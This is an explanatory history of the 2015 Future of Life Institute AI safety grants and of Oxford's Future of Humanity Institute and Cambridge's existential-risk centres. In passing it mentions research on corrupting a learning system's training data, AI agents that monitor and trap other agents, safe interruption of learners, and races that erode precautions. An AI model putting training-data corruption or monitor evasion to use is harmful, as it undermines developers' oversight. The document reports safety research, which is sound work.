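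Owain Evans, a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, studied people whose choices are inconsistent. His example of a bias is procrastination, which psychologists often model with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward of size *A* after a delay of *D* days feels worth *A* / (1 + *kD*), where *k* measures impatience. If *k* = 1, a person choosing between 6 units of pleasure on day 10 and 10 units on day 11 prefers the 10 units when asked on day 0, but switches to the 6 units when day 10 arrives.

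| When the person considers the choice | Value of 6 on day 10 | Value of 10 on day 11 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 6/11 = 0.55 | 10/12 = 0.83 | The larger reward |
| Day 10 | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 | The smaller reward |

If a person plans to wait for a larger reward but then takes a smaller one, an algorithm that assumes she acts optimally will infer that she values the smaller reward more. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, reports that Evans wanted algorithms that estimate biases and preferences together, and that he planned to check their conclusions against people's own judgements. Evans (2020) lists the grant on his CV as a three-year award shared with Andreas Stuhlmüller.

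Inferring people's values from their behaviour is difficult because the same behaviour can fit many combinations of values and biases. Someone who sleeps six hours a night may lack self-control, or may care more about work than sleep. The Future of Life Institute later reported that some researchers feared inverse reinforcement learning might never be able to distinguish values from biases. Asking people about their values helps, but their answers are also biased.

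Christiano proposed that a system should act as its human operator would have directed if the operator had been involved. This would take less effort than consulting someone about every decision and be safer than letting the system pursue a fixed goal. He noted that the system might predict the operator wrongly, and that the operator might not understand the decision well enough to judge it. Long Ouyang studied misunderstood instructions on a much more modest scale, in software that writes programs from a user's description. When asked for a word that starts with the letter *a*, such software might return just "a".

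### Knowing when a system will fail

Liang started from the assumption, built into most machine learning, that a system will meet the same kind of data in use as in training. He wanted to replace it with a whole family of possible conditions and to choose the model that does best in the worst of them. This is minimax optimisation:

choose the model *m* that minimises max over *Q* of (expected error of *m* under *Q*)

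where *Q* ranges over the conditions in the family. Suppose that 95% of the images used to train a car's vision system show clear weather and 5% show fog.

| Model | Error in clear weather | Error in fog | Average error in training | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 3.4% | 30% |
| B | 5% | 8% | 5.2% | 8% |

Ordinary training would select A, while minimax would select B. B has a higher error rate on a normal day, and it is protected only against the family of conditions that the designers chose, so a model that is robust to fog may still fail in a flood.

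For that reason Liang also proposed tests that run while the system is in use, detect when its assumptions have failed and trigger a fallback. He wanted a system to be able to answer "I don't know" when a user asks how many painkillers to take. In an interview, *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016), he argued that average accuracy is a poor guide in such cases, asking "what is one to do with an 80 percent reliable system?" A third part of his project aimed to develop models that learn the process behind the data and so are more likely to predict correctly for the right reasons.

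Dietterich concentrated on kinds of objects the system has never seen, which he called "unknown unknowns". A standard image classifier with a thousand categories will put every object into one of them. His remedy was to give each object an anomaly score and sound an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A car might then slow down and pull over.

The hard part is setting the threshold, because there are no labelled examples of objects that nobody anticipated. His team eventually developed a method that uses an unlabelled sample from the real world and an estimate of how much of it is new. Suppose a sample of 1,000 objects contains about 100 new ones. If 5% of familiar objects in the training data score above a certain threshold, about 45 of the 900 familiar objects in the sample should too. If 144 objects in the sample score above it, about 99 of them must be new, so the threshold catches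 99% of the new objects. If the team overestimates the number of new objects, the method sets a lower threshold, which gives more false alarms but misses fewer new objects.

This is a clever way around the missing labels, but it depends on a representative sample. It offers no guarantee for kinds of objects that first appear on the roads after the team has collected its data.

In the same group, Brian Ziebart wanted to make predictions by assuming the worst data consistent with past observations, because standard methods tend to become overconfident in new situations. Fuxin Li planned to estimate a deep network's confidence by measuring how far an input lies from the region where the network works well. Benjamin Rubinstein planned to write software that searches for ways to deceive a learning system or corrupt its training data.

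### Proofs and guarantees

André Platzer had built KeYmaera, a verification tool for machines whose software controls physical motion. He had used it on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, but only with considerable effort. His grant funded work to reduce that effort and extend the tool to systems that use more AI.

A car approaching an obstacle is a simple example of such a proof. At speed *v* and braking power *b*, it needs *v*²/2*b* to stop. If its software makes a decision only every *t* seconds and may accelerate at rate *a* in between, the car needs more room before it can safely choose to accelerate:

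*v*²/2*b* + (1 + *a*/*b*)(*vt* + *at*²/2)

At 20 metres per second, with *b* = 5, *a* = 2 and *t* = 0.5, the distance is about 54 metres, compared with 40 for stopping alone. A proof establishes the rule for every speed, not just the speeds somebody tested. The proof still holds only if the sensors measure the gap correctly and the brakes work. When a neural network measures the gap, the assumption that the measurement is correct is probably the least reliable part of the argument.

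Alex Aiken, at Stanford, wanted to verify software that calculates probabilities. Bugs in such software are hard to notice because a faulty program may not crash, but return 27% when the answer is 31%. Aiken proposed to build four standard algorithms, each with a formal proof that it does what its mathematics requires. Some of these algorithms give only approximate answers even when the code is perfect. Stefano Ermon, also at Stanford, worked on that problem and wanted fast approximations that come with a certificate of their accuracy.

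### Ethical constraints and explanations

Francesca Rossi's project at Padova concerned groups of people and machines that make decisions together, for example about a patient's treatment. Ordinary voting methods use only the members' preferences. Rossi proposed to add safety constraints and ethical principles, give some principles priority over others, and limit the probability of violating them. If the limit for a serious ethical rule were 1%, the system would exclude an option with a 10% risk of breaking it, even if everybody liked that option, and then rank the others. The logic is manageable once somebody has supplied the rules and probabilities, but supplying them is difficult. Rossi also planned to have machines learn some of the principles.

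Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke, and his colleagues in philosophy and psychology objected to AI systems that judge actions only by their consequences, because people also consider rights, promises, intentions and family roles. The team planned to identify such features using moral philosophy, surveys and machine learning on human judgements, then weigh them using game theory and voting theory. The team acknowledged that people's moral judgements are often seriously flawed, which is a problem for a system that learns from them. It suggested that people could notice their own partiality by comparing their judgements with the system's. That would work for random mistakes, but the system would also learn any prejudice that most of the respondents share.

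Daniel Weld, at the University of Washington, looked for ways to stop planning algorithms from knowingly causing harmful side effects. Adrian Weller, at Cambridge, proposed a one-year study of AI agents that watch other agents, report suspicious behaviour and perhaps set traps for them.

Manuela Veloso's project at Carnegie Mellon aimed to make robots explain their actions. Her group had mobile robots that carried out tasks in buildings. It planned to analyse their logs of sensor readings and actions so that a person could ask why a robot had taken a particular route and correct it if necessary. These explanations rely on knowing how the robot's behaviours fit together, so the approach is well suited to a robot whose engineers designed those behaviours, but less so to a large neural network that learned them.

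### Systems that modify themselves

The competition funded researchers who disagreed about how to make self-improving AI safe. MIRI's researchers wanted mathematical proofs that a successor system would be safe, and Ramana Kumar at Cambridge received $36,750 to implement some of their partial solutions in proof-checking software. Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, who also received a grant, thought this approach was "not proving much at all".

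One of Steunebrink's objections drew on Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's. If a formal system of the relevant kind can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can already prove *P*. An AI that relies on proofs may therefore have to give each successor a weaker system than its own, which is the obstacle MIRI was trying to get round. Steunebrink also argued that proofs depend on idealised assumptions about the world, and that useful modifications with provable benefits would be extremely hard to find.

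His alternative was a system that makes many small, reversible changes to itself, tests each one against experience, and keeps those that work. Its developers would put it under pressure while it was still weak to see whether it kept to its constraints. This is much closer to how engineers build things, and it avoids Löb's theorem. But a weak system's good behaviour is limited evidence of how a strong one will behave, because the strong one will have options that nobody could test earlier. MIRI wanted proofs for this reason, so neither side could fully answer the other.

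Seth Herd, at Colorado, studied a related problem in a simplified model of the brain's motivational system. He wanted to know whether the goals the designers gave the model would drift as it learned.

### Law, weapons, economics and forecasting

Peter Asaro of The New School asked who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm. Its makers may have been unable to predict what it would do, and no one can sue the system itself because it is not a legal person. He planned a book on the question, with recommendations for policymakers.

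Heather Roff, at the University of Denver, worked on autonomous weapons. Several governments had adopted "meaningful human control" as a standard in international discussions but had not defined it. She proposed to define it with engineers, lawyers and diplomats, and to publish a database of existing weapons with autonomous functions. Roff described the problem as already pressing. Her project had little to do with superintelligence, though a clear definition of human control could presumably help with other kinds of AI.

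Michael Webb, a doctoral student at Stanford, studied taxes in an increasingly automated economy. If every person without a job receives half of a worker's income, workers must pay about 6% of their income in taxes when 10% of people have no job, and 75% when 60% have none. High taxes discourage the effort that produces new technology, so automation could undermine further technological progress. Webb wanted to find the best sequence of taxes and subsidies for managing the transition.

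The largest grants in this group funded economic research on how multiple AIs interact. Michael Wellman at Michigan planned to simulate markets full of trading algorithms and look for ways they could cause a crash. David Parkes at Harvard wanted to design rules that would make it in the interest of AIs with different owners to behave well.

Four smaller projects dealt with forecasts and priorities. Seth Baum planned to map the steps that could lead to superintelligence and estimate their probabilities. Bart Selman wanted to use computational complexity theory to estimate how far AI could improve beyond human level. Grace compared the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers.

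Owen Cotton-Barratt's project was about how to divide money between near-term and long-term safety research, a choice FLI's reviewers had also faced. He argued that direct work on safety was the better investment if human-level AI was close, but that theory and training new researchers mattered more if it was distant, because later researchers could still do the direct work. He planned to estimate the probabilities and recommend a balance.

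## What did Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute look like?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was ten years old when it won the competition's largest award. In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who wrote about the future, gave Oxford University more than £70 million. Nick Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy, had heard that Martin wanted to fund research on the future and had made his case to the university's development office. A small part of the gift paid for a few people at FHI for three years, as Ough (2025) recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy*.

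FHI therefore belonged to two parts of the university. The Oxford Martin School, created with Martin's gift, supports research that crosses departments and provided most of FHI's money. The Faculty of Philosophy hosted the institute, and outside members of the faculty sat on the panels that chose its staff. The School stopped funding FHI in 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). After that, FHI depended on outside funders but still needed the philosophers' approval to hire.

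FHI began with Bostrom and three salaried researchers, who at first worked largely on the ethics of improving human abilities, partly because the European Union was paying for a project on it. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, was one of the three. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) dates the institute's shift to AI to a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009. The chapter on AI grew until it became "Superintelligence".

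### Staff and income

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) grew by a third in 2016, to around 24 people, so it must have had about 18 the year before. Both figures slightly overstate its size because they include support staff and research associates, and some associates, such as Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, had their main jobs elsewhere. FHI's annual review for 2016 names only about five employees who seem to have worked mainly on AI, although Bostrom and others also spent much of their time on it.

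Few of the staff were conventional philosophers. Toby Ord had moved to philosophy from computer science, Owen Cotton-Barratt was a mathematician, and Eric Drexler was an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. Piers Millett, who joined in 2016, had worked on the Biological Weapons Convention at the United Nations.

The main sources of money were:

| Funder | Period | Amount | Purpose |
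|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | General |
| Martin School, second grant | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Effects of future technology |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Risks shared by the whole insurance industry |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million | Various |
| Future of Life Institute | Awarded 2015 | $1.8 million | AI safety and strategy |
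| European Research Council | Awarded 2015 | €2 million | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million | General |
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | 2018 | Up to £13.3 million | General, with part reserved for hiring |

The $1.8 million matches the total awarded to Bostrom's centre, Owain Evans's project and Cotton-Barratt's project, although the last award went through the Centre for Effective Altruism.

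Sandberg says 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. These percentages fit the first four rows but leave out the European projects and the 2015 AI grants, so they are better read as shares of FHI's core income. If the School's second grant and Amlin's money arrived evenly, together they provided about £625,000 in 2014, or roughly $1 million. Open Philanthropy put FHI's annual budget in 2015 at about $1 million.

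In 2015, soon after "Superintelligence" was published, FHI's researchers won funding worth several times that annual budget, to be spent over several years. FHI raised another £1.4 million in pledges in 2016.

### The first post for machine intelligence

FHI's first post funded specifically for AI safety was probably the Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship on machine superintelligence. The advertisement, which Sandberg (2012) forwarded to a mailing list, offered three years at £29,099 to £39,107 a year. Candidates could come from computer science, mathematics or philosophy. The fellow would study the long-term future of machine intelligence and would not have to build any AI applications. Daniel Dewey got the job and still held the title when he helped draft the research priorities document, according to the author note in Russell and colleagues.

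Tamas, a technology investor, presumably paid Dewey's salary. Sandberg's final report records £225,000 from an unnamed private donor, which supplemented the Martin School's second grant in the same years. Three years of Dewey's salary would have cost at most about £117,000 before pension and other employment costs, so the donation could have covered it, but this doesn't establish that Tamas was the donor.

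There are two earlier candidates. The first is Stuart Armstrong, whom FHI hired in 2011 and whom Sandberg describes as a technical AI safety researcher from the start. The second is a James Martin fellowship on AI and superintelligence, which ran only from January to September 2012. ILLC's *Postdoctoral fellowship*, a notice from Amsterdam's institute for logic, gives a deadline five weeks before the Tamas post's. The James Martin fellowship's name suggests that Martin's general support funded it. The Tamas fellowship was longer and had a dedicated donor. The arrangement lasted, and by 2016 Armstrong and Evans both held fellowships under Tamas's name.

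### The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre

The $1.5 million award was for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI strategy, the study of how governments, firms and researchers should handle the arrival of very capable AI. *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the Future of Life Institute's surviving summary of the proposal, draws an analogy with nuclear fission, arguing that governments created catastrophic risks by making policy only after the technology existed. It argues that safety measures for AI might take decades to put into effect, so they had to be developed before machines that surpass people in most subjects became feasible. The centre would design and test such policies for governments and industry.

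It is hard to write policies so early, without knowing what the systems will be like or who will build them. But some questions, such as how to stop competitors from neglecting safety, arguably don't depend much on those details.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed the entire award under Bostrom at Oxford, and Oxford's announcements did not state Cambridge's share. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) names both Bostrom and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as leaders. Ó hÉigeartaigh had been an administrator at FHI before he became the first executive director of CSER, the Cambridge partner. By September 2016 Bostrom had the title of director, according to *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016).

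FHI and CSER also recruited separately. In December 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote on the Future of Life Institute's website that FHI was looking for AI safety researchers and CSER for a postdoc in AI policy. In 2016 FHI hired Miles Brundage as the centre's policy research fellow. He helped organise a joint workshop on malicious uses of AI, held in February 2017, and expected participants from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft.

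The centre barely existed apart from its hosts. It had a name, a director who already directed FHI, at least one designated researcher, who worked at FHI, and a page on FHI's website. It was more a shared research programme than an institution. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) all but acknowledged this at the outset by stating that the money would make FHI the world's largest institute for research on smarter-than-human AI.

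FLI had offered centre grants to found standing research groups, but this one mostly enlarged two that already existed. This was probably a sensible use of the money. The award was $500,000 a year for three years, half of FHI's budget, and an existing institute could start hiring without first finding offices and administrators. But when the hosts lost staff or closed, the centre had no resources of its own.

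### What FHI worked on in 2016

FHI divided its research into technical AI safety, AI strategy, biotechnology and "macrostrategy", its term for research on which present actions most affect the long-term future.

Google's DeepMind was FHI's most important outside partner for technical work. Researchers from the two organisations met every week and held a monthly seminar, alternating between Oxford and London. At one seminar, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind presented his work on models of agents, and Evans led a discussion of Stuart Russell's cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning. Orseau and Armstrong also wrote a paper on how to interrupt a learning system safely. The meetings gave FHI regular contact with people building advanced systems, which MIRI's researchers mostly lacked.

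In one project, Evans, David Krueger, Jan Leike and John Salvatier studied agents that must give something up to see their rewards. This assumption is realistic when the reward is a person's judgement, because people's time is expensive. Suppose an agent will choose ten times between option A, which it knows is worth 5, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 0 every time or 8 every time.

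| What the agent does | If B is worth 0 | If B is worth 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Tries B once, pays to see the result, then keeps the better option | 45 minus the price | 80 minus the price | 62.5 minus the price |

The agent should give up any amount below 12.5 for feedback. If it had only one choice left, it should give up nothing, because it could not use what it learned. An agent with a long future therefore has good reason to ask for human feedback early and little reason to ask later. This is efficient as long as the situation stays the same, but risky if it changes after the agent has stopped asking.

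Leike also worked with Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI on a more abstract problem from game theory. A player learning to predict others can be sure of succeeding only if it starts by giving some probability to what they really do. But the others are reasoning about that player in the same way, so their strategies may be more complicated than any it considered. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a set of strategies large enough to include the best responses to its own members. Much like the rest of MIRI's mathematics, their solution was for idealised players with more computing power than any real machine.

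Ten people from MIRI flew to Oxford in May for a week-long workshop on controlling AI. FHI and MIRI then ran a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley, which drew more than fifty people from 25 institutions.

FHI thought it had a comparative advantage in AI strategy and planned to focus on it even more in 2017. In a paper on openness, Bostrom considered what would happen if developers published their research freely. Publication spreads the benefits, but it can also keep competitors close together and so intensify a race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled such races mathematically. In their model, each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and a winner-take-all prize may push all of them to do so. The model shows how this could happen, but not how strong the pressure is on real laboratories.

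Some of this work reached governments. Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to a committee of the British parliament in the spring of 2016. The committee cited a submission from him and colleagues when it recommended a standing commission on AI. In January 2017, the government announced that it intended to create such a commission.

The rest of the institute's work had little to do with AI. Ord, Sandberg and Drexler were finishing a paper on why people have seen no sign of extraterrestrial civilisations. Millett attended meetings on biological weapons. The philosophers William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves joined to set up a separate centre for the academic study of effective altruism.

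### Freedom and dependence

FHI's researchers did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in conventional journals. Bostrom held few planning meetings and tried to protect his staff from administration. In the institute's early years, hardly any university department would have paid people to write about superintelligence, so this protection probably mattered more than any particular project.

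FHI's researchers had less freedom than it seems, because for a decade someone had to raise the money for their work. Sandberg recalls that in the early years they sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. The Amlin project is a later example. Insurers all relied on the same few catastrophe models, so one mistake in a model could hurt many companies at once. This was a good question with an indirect connection to existential risk, but FHI took it up because Amlin brought the problem and £900,000.

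Jobs were also insecure. Contracts usually lasted two or three years, and only about 30% of the people who took one received an offer to stay. Sandberg defends short contracts because dismissing anyone at Oxford was practically impossible, so they let FHI take chances on unusual candidates. Such contracts must also have put off good researchers who wanted a career. A 2015 advertisement, *Research position on AI at Future of Humanity Institute*, offered an AI safety researcher two years at £30,434 to £37,394, while technology companies were competing for the same people. Leike joined in 2016 and moved to DeepMind by the end of the year, but remained an FHI research associate.

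The philosophy faculty's appointment rules suited a department that replaced one specialist with another, and Sandberg writes that they made it almost impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines. The faculty was a natural home for Bostrom in 2005, but a much less natural one for an institute of engineers, mathematicians and policy analysts.

Open Philanthropy largely solved FHI's funding problem. Its 2017 grant went mainly to reserves and new hires, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that paid it. The 2018 gift was the largest in the faculty's history, with £6 million committed immediately and more to follow as FHI recruited. FHI opened a two-year programme for young researchers and scholarships for doctoral students, and reached around 40 staff just before the pandemic. But every new post still had to go through the faculty's administrators. A large part of the 2018 gift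 remained unspent, which Sandberg attributes to the faculty's limited capacity to hire and to the freezes that followed.

### The dispute with the faculty

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that former members believed the restrictions were meant to throttle their work. Several said relations had worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018.

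Their complaints were mostly about delay. An administrator at FHI invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the effort of reading and writing 308 emails, which was what it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, told Ough that a donor had offered money to expand it worldwide. The university would have found the grant too difficult to administer, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

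Much of the case against FHI also comes from its own members. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments, used the wrong email system, and once left the faculty paying for a visitor's phone card. They also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which Oxford did not appreciate. When Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, his letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg admits that FHI invested too little in university politics and kept its informal structure after outgrowing it.

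By June 2022 the staff had shrunk to its 2017 level. In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, along with an apology. He did so because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. Until then he could not work for FHI, and his colleagues say the university would not discuss the institute's future with anyone but its director.

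Senior staff considered appointing a chief executive to manage FHI, leaving the university, or moving to the Faculty of Physics. Some suspected the philosophers of blocking the move to physics, but Ough reports no evidence of this. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

The university has offered very little explanation for closing FHI. It wrote that "we regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research," that it had decided to close FHI after such consideration, and that it recognised the institute's important contribution. It sent Ough the same statement in reply to detailed questions, and the faculty chair declined to comment. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part.

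This explanation is credible but incomplete. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have started the trouble, although it surely left FHI with fewer defenders. Sandberg also mentions the faculty's limited capacity in his account of the unspent gift. But limited capacity doesn't explain why Oxford could not add administrators for an institute with millions of pounds on offer, or let it move.

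The university as a whole also saw some value in the research. Its submission to REF 2021, the national assessment of university research, credited FHI's work with new safety policies in AI development and with making AI safety a subject for philanthropy. The Global Priorities Institute, which Greaves went on to direct in the same faculty, stayed open after FHI closed. Ough describes it as more academically legible, which suggests that the faculty could tolerate research on big questions about the future when the researchers worked more like other philosophers. However, nearly all the detailed testimony comes from FHI's side, and a full account from the faculty might change this assessment.

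### Where the people and projects went

Dafoe had joined FHI in 2017 to set up a programme on the governance of AI, which became the institute's biggest team. The team had already left the university, in 2021, to escape the faculty's restrictions, and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

Leike went from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he led alignment research, and then to Anthropic. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safer AI. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, and Drexler continued to work on AI strategy. Bostrom told Ough that FHI's closure was a relief and that he wished he had shut it down himself in 2019 or 2020. Ord stayed in Oxford and took up AI governance at the Martin School, which had originally funded FHI.

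## How did Cambridge come to have two centres?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Oxford's partner in the joint AI strategy centre, launched publicly in November 2012 but had no researcher of its own until September 2015. In December 2015, when CSER had two researchers, a proposal written there won £10 million for a second centre at Cambridge.

### A centre without researchers

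CSER began with a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011, which the philosopher Huw Price shared with Jaan Tallinn, who would later pay for the Puerto Rico conference. Price asked Tallinn what he did these days, and Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay attention to the risk from AI. According to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015), Price was startled to hear this from someone so successful in the computer industry. At Cambridge, Price spoke to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had published *Our Final Century?*, a book on threats to humanity, almost ten years earlier. They invited Tallinn to give a public lecture, and when the three met, they agreed to found a centre.

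They did not all want the same kind of centre. Tallinn recalled three visions: a centre close to the British government, a centre that would give the subject more impact in the world, and a centre for in-depth academic research (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary*, 2021). He also thought the study of existential risk had lacked money, talent and reputation in 2011.

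The founders first worked on the centre's reputation. Their advisory board included Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers. Price said they had chosen highly respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". This approach also had a drawback. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist who joined CSER later, remembered press articles in her first week about "supermen saving the world", and worried that outsiders would dismiss the centre as a vanity project.

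Famous names did not bring in money either. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER while still working at FHI, told Hebden that people wrongly assume a university will pay for a centre if its founders are well known. In January 2013 Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, the application passed the first two rounds, and CSER expected to hire a full team in spring 2014 if the application succeeded. The application must have failed, because no such team appeared and Ó hÉigeartaigh's later list of grants doesn't include it.

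Tallinn kept the centre going with a seed donation, which paid for lectures, workshops, fundraising and part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) hosted the centre.

### The first grants and posts

The fundraising finally worked in 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Curriculum Vitae* lists three CSER grants, worth £1.8 million, £0.8 million and £0.3 million, besides the £1 million award shared with Oxford. The largest came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, whose *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* gives the amount as $2,744,668 for October 2015 to September 2018.

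CSER advertised its first research posts in March 2015, seeking up to four postdocs from almost any discipline. In *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*, Ó hÉigeartaigh asked readers of the web forum LessWrong to spread the word. One reader asked what the three named supervisors, an economist, a conservation biologist and a geographer, had in common, and pointed out that a postdoc at a new interdisciplinary centre may have nobody qualified to supervise the work.

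Price replied that the three wanted to apply their expertise to extreme risks from new technologies, and that a list of eligible fields would exclude people with ideas the founders hadn't had. He expected postdocs to publish mainly in their home disciplines and then build their careers there. Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed finding outside advisers where CSER had no expert. Their answers were reasonable for a postdoc with a secure discipline to return to, but less so for one who wanted a career in existential risk.

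CSER hired Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science who had been working at Google, in September 2015, Yang Liu in October and Bonnie Wintle in February 2016. It then advertised four more posts, funded by the Templeton money. By August 2016 it had eight researchers (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2016) but hardly any administrators, because most of its grants did not allow it to hire them. Without new money, all of its funding would end in September 2018.

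### AI's share of CSER's work

Worry about AI had brought Price and Tallinn together, but CSER never specialised in AI. Under Rees's influence, it quickly took on synthetic biology, climate change and geoengineering. Its first monthly seminar, in March 2015, was about experiments that make bird flu spread between ferrets. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch combined the small chance of an accident with the enormous number of deaths a pandemic could cause, and estimated that a year of such research in one laboratory was equivalent to killing at least 2,000 people. Derek Smith, who had co-authored one of the studies, answered that the world needed the results to decide how much to spend on preparing for a natural pandemic.

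In the summer of 2016, two of CSER's ten research areas were about AI. One was a working group on AI milestones, and the other was decision theory. Of the seven researchers CSER named besides Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, only Liu worked mainly on AI.

Liu's subject was close to MIRI's. One question in the Templeton project was whether an agent who is still deciding what to do can assign a probability to her own choice. Suppose she is 90% sure that she will take the train. If she really believes this, she should be willing to bet on it at matching odds. But once she has bet, she has a new reason to take the train, so her prediction has affected the choice it was about. Any machine that chooses by predicting the results of its actions has to deal with this problem. CSER hoped that Liu would connect MIRI's work on such problems with academic decision theorists.

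AI had a larger place in CSER's plans for the following year. Of six further priorities, three were about AI: technical safety, strategy, and the governance of autonomous weapons. A fourth, on AI and cybersecurity, was only a possibility. For the technical work, CSER intended to collaborate with the new centre and with Adrian Weller, who held one of Cambridge's two small grants from FLI.

### The Leverhulme Trust's call

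The money for the new centre came from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in all subjects and had no particular interest in AI. On 10 December 2014 the Trust announced a competition for new research centres, each of which could receive up to £10 million over ten years (*Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015*, 2015). It wanted bold, "disruptive" research on a subject that mattered to contemporary societies, preferably with an unusual mix of disciplines. Each British university could submit one bid as the lead institution.

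The call came out about three weeks before the Puerto Rico conference and five weeks before Musk's donation, so neither can have prompted it. The two events may well have helped the bid, which CSER was developing in the months when AI safety suddenly became respectable.

Because each university could submit only one bid, much of the competition took place inside the universities. In *Picking Winners* (2015), a university research officer describes receiving ten proposals for a single place. A panel from several faculties had to compare them, although the proposals had little in common. Cambridge had to make the same kind of choice, so a proposal on the future of AI had to win the university's support before the Trust saw it. This is a stronger sign of local support than a grant to one professor would be.

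The research officer also reports that the proposed centre had to be realistic yet have no equivalent anywhere in the world, which was awkward for CSER. A centre that studied only catastrophic risks from AI would have looked much like FHI. One that covered every aspect of AI, with FHI as a partner, avoided this problem. This probably also helps explain why the Cambridge team proposed a separate institution instead of an enlarged CSER, although none of them gave it as a reason.

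The Trust chose four centres. Cambridge announced its centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, on 3 December 2015. The other three, according to the Leverhulme Trust (2016), were for forensic science at Dundee, the design of new materials at Liverpool, and climate change at Sheffield. The £10 million for Cambridge was then worth about $15 million, more than twice the total FLI had awarded to its 37 winners, although it had to last much longer and cover much more than safety.

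### One grant, four universities

Price became academic director, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who worked on machine learning, became his deputy. Three other universities had "spokes", each led by a well-known researcher.

| University | Lead | Known share of the grant | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge (host) | Price and Ghahramani | Not announced | First posts in technical AI safety, forecasting, policy and philosophy |
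| Oxford | Nick Bostrom, FHI | Not announced | One of the first nine projects |
| Imperial College London | Murray Shanahan | Not announced | Kinds of intelligence |
| Berkeley | Stuart Russell | About $1.5 million over ten years | Value alignment |

Berkeley's figure comes from Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), which lists it among Russell's existing funding for his own research and his students. It was $150,000 a year, about a tenth of the grant. An article on *Murray Shanahan* quotes a Wired report that Bostrom, Shanahan and Russell were each leading one of the nine projects. Russell's was presumably the one on value alignment, his subject. Shanahan, who studied robots that reason, was also a senior scientist at DeepMind.

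The organisers expected to create about ten postdoctoral posts across the partners. They first chose an executive director, Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat. The centre opened in Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities on 19 October 2016, with Hawking as a speaker. Most researchers were not due to start until April 2017, sixteen months after the award.

Each project had an academic leader, and most employed at least one postdoc. Price, writing for the European Philosophy of Science Association, described the projects as the "root structure" of a new community, because each was also a way to reach researchers in other fields. At first glance the two Cambridge centres look similar, since Price helped to lead both and both relied on philosophers. They differed in more important ways:

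| | CSER | Leverhulme Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Threats to human survival, including AI | All effects of AI, good and bad |
| Disciplines | Philosophy, law, biology, risk analysis | Philosophy, computer science, psychology, social science |
| Time horizon | Mostly future technologies and generations | Present day to the distant future |
| Early funding | £2.9 million in three grants | £10 million in one grant |
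| Funded until | September 2018 | About 2026 |

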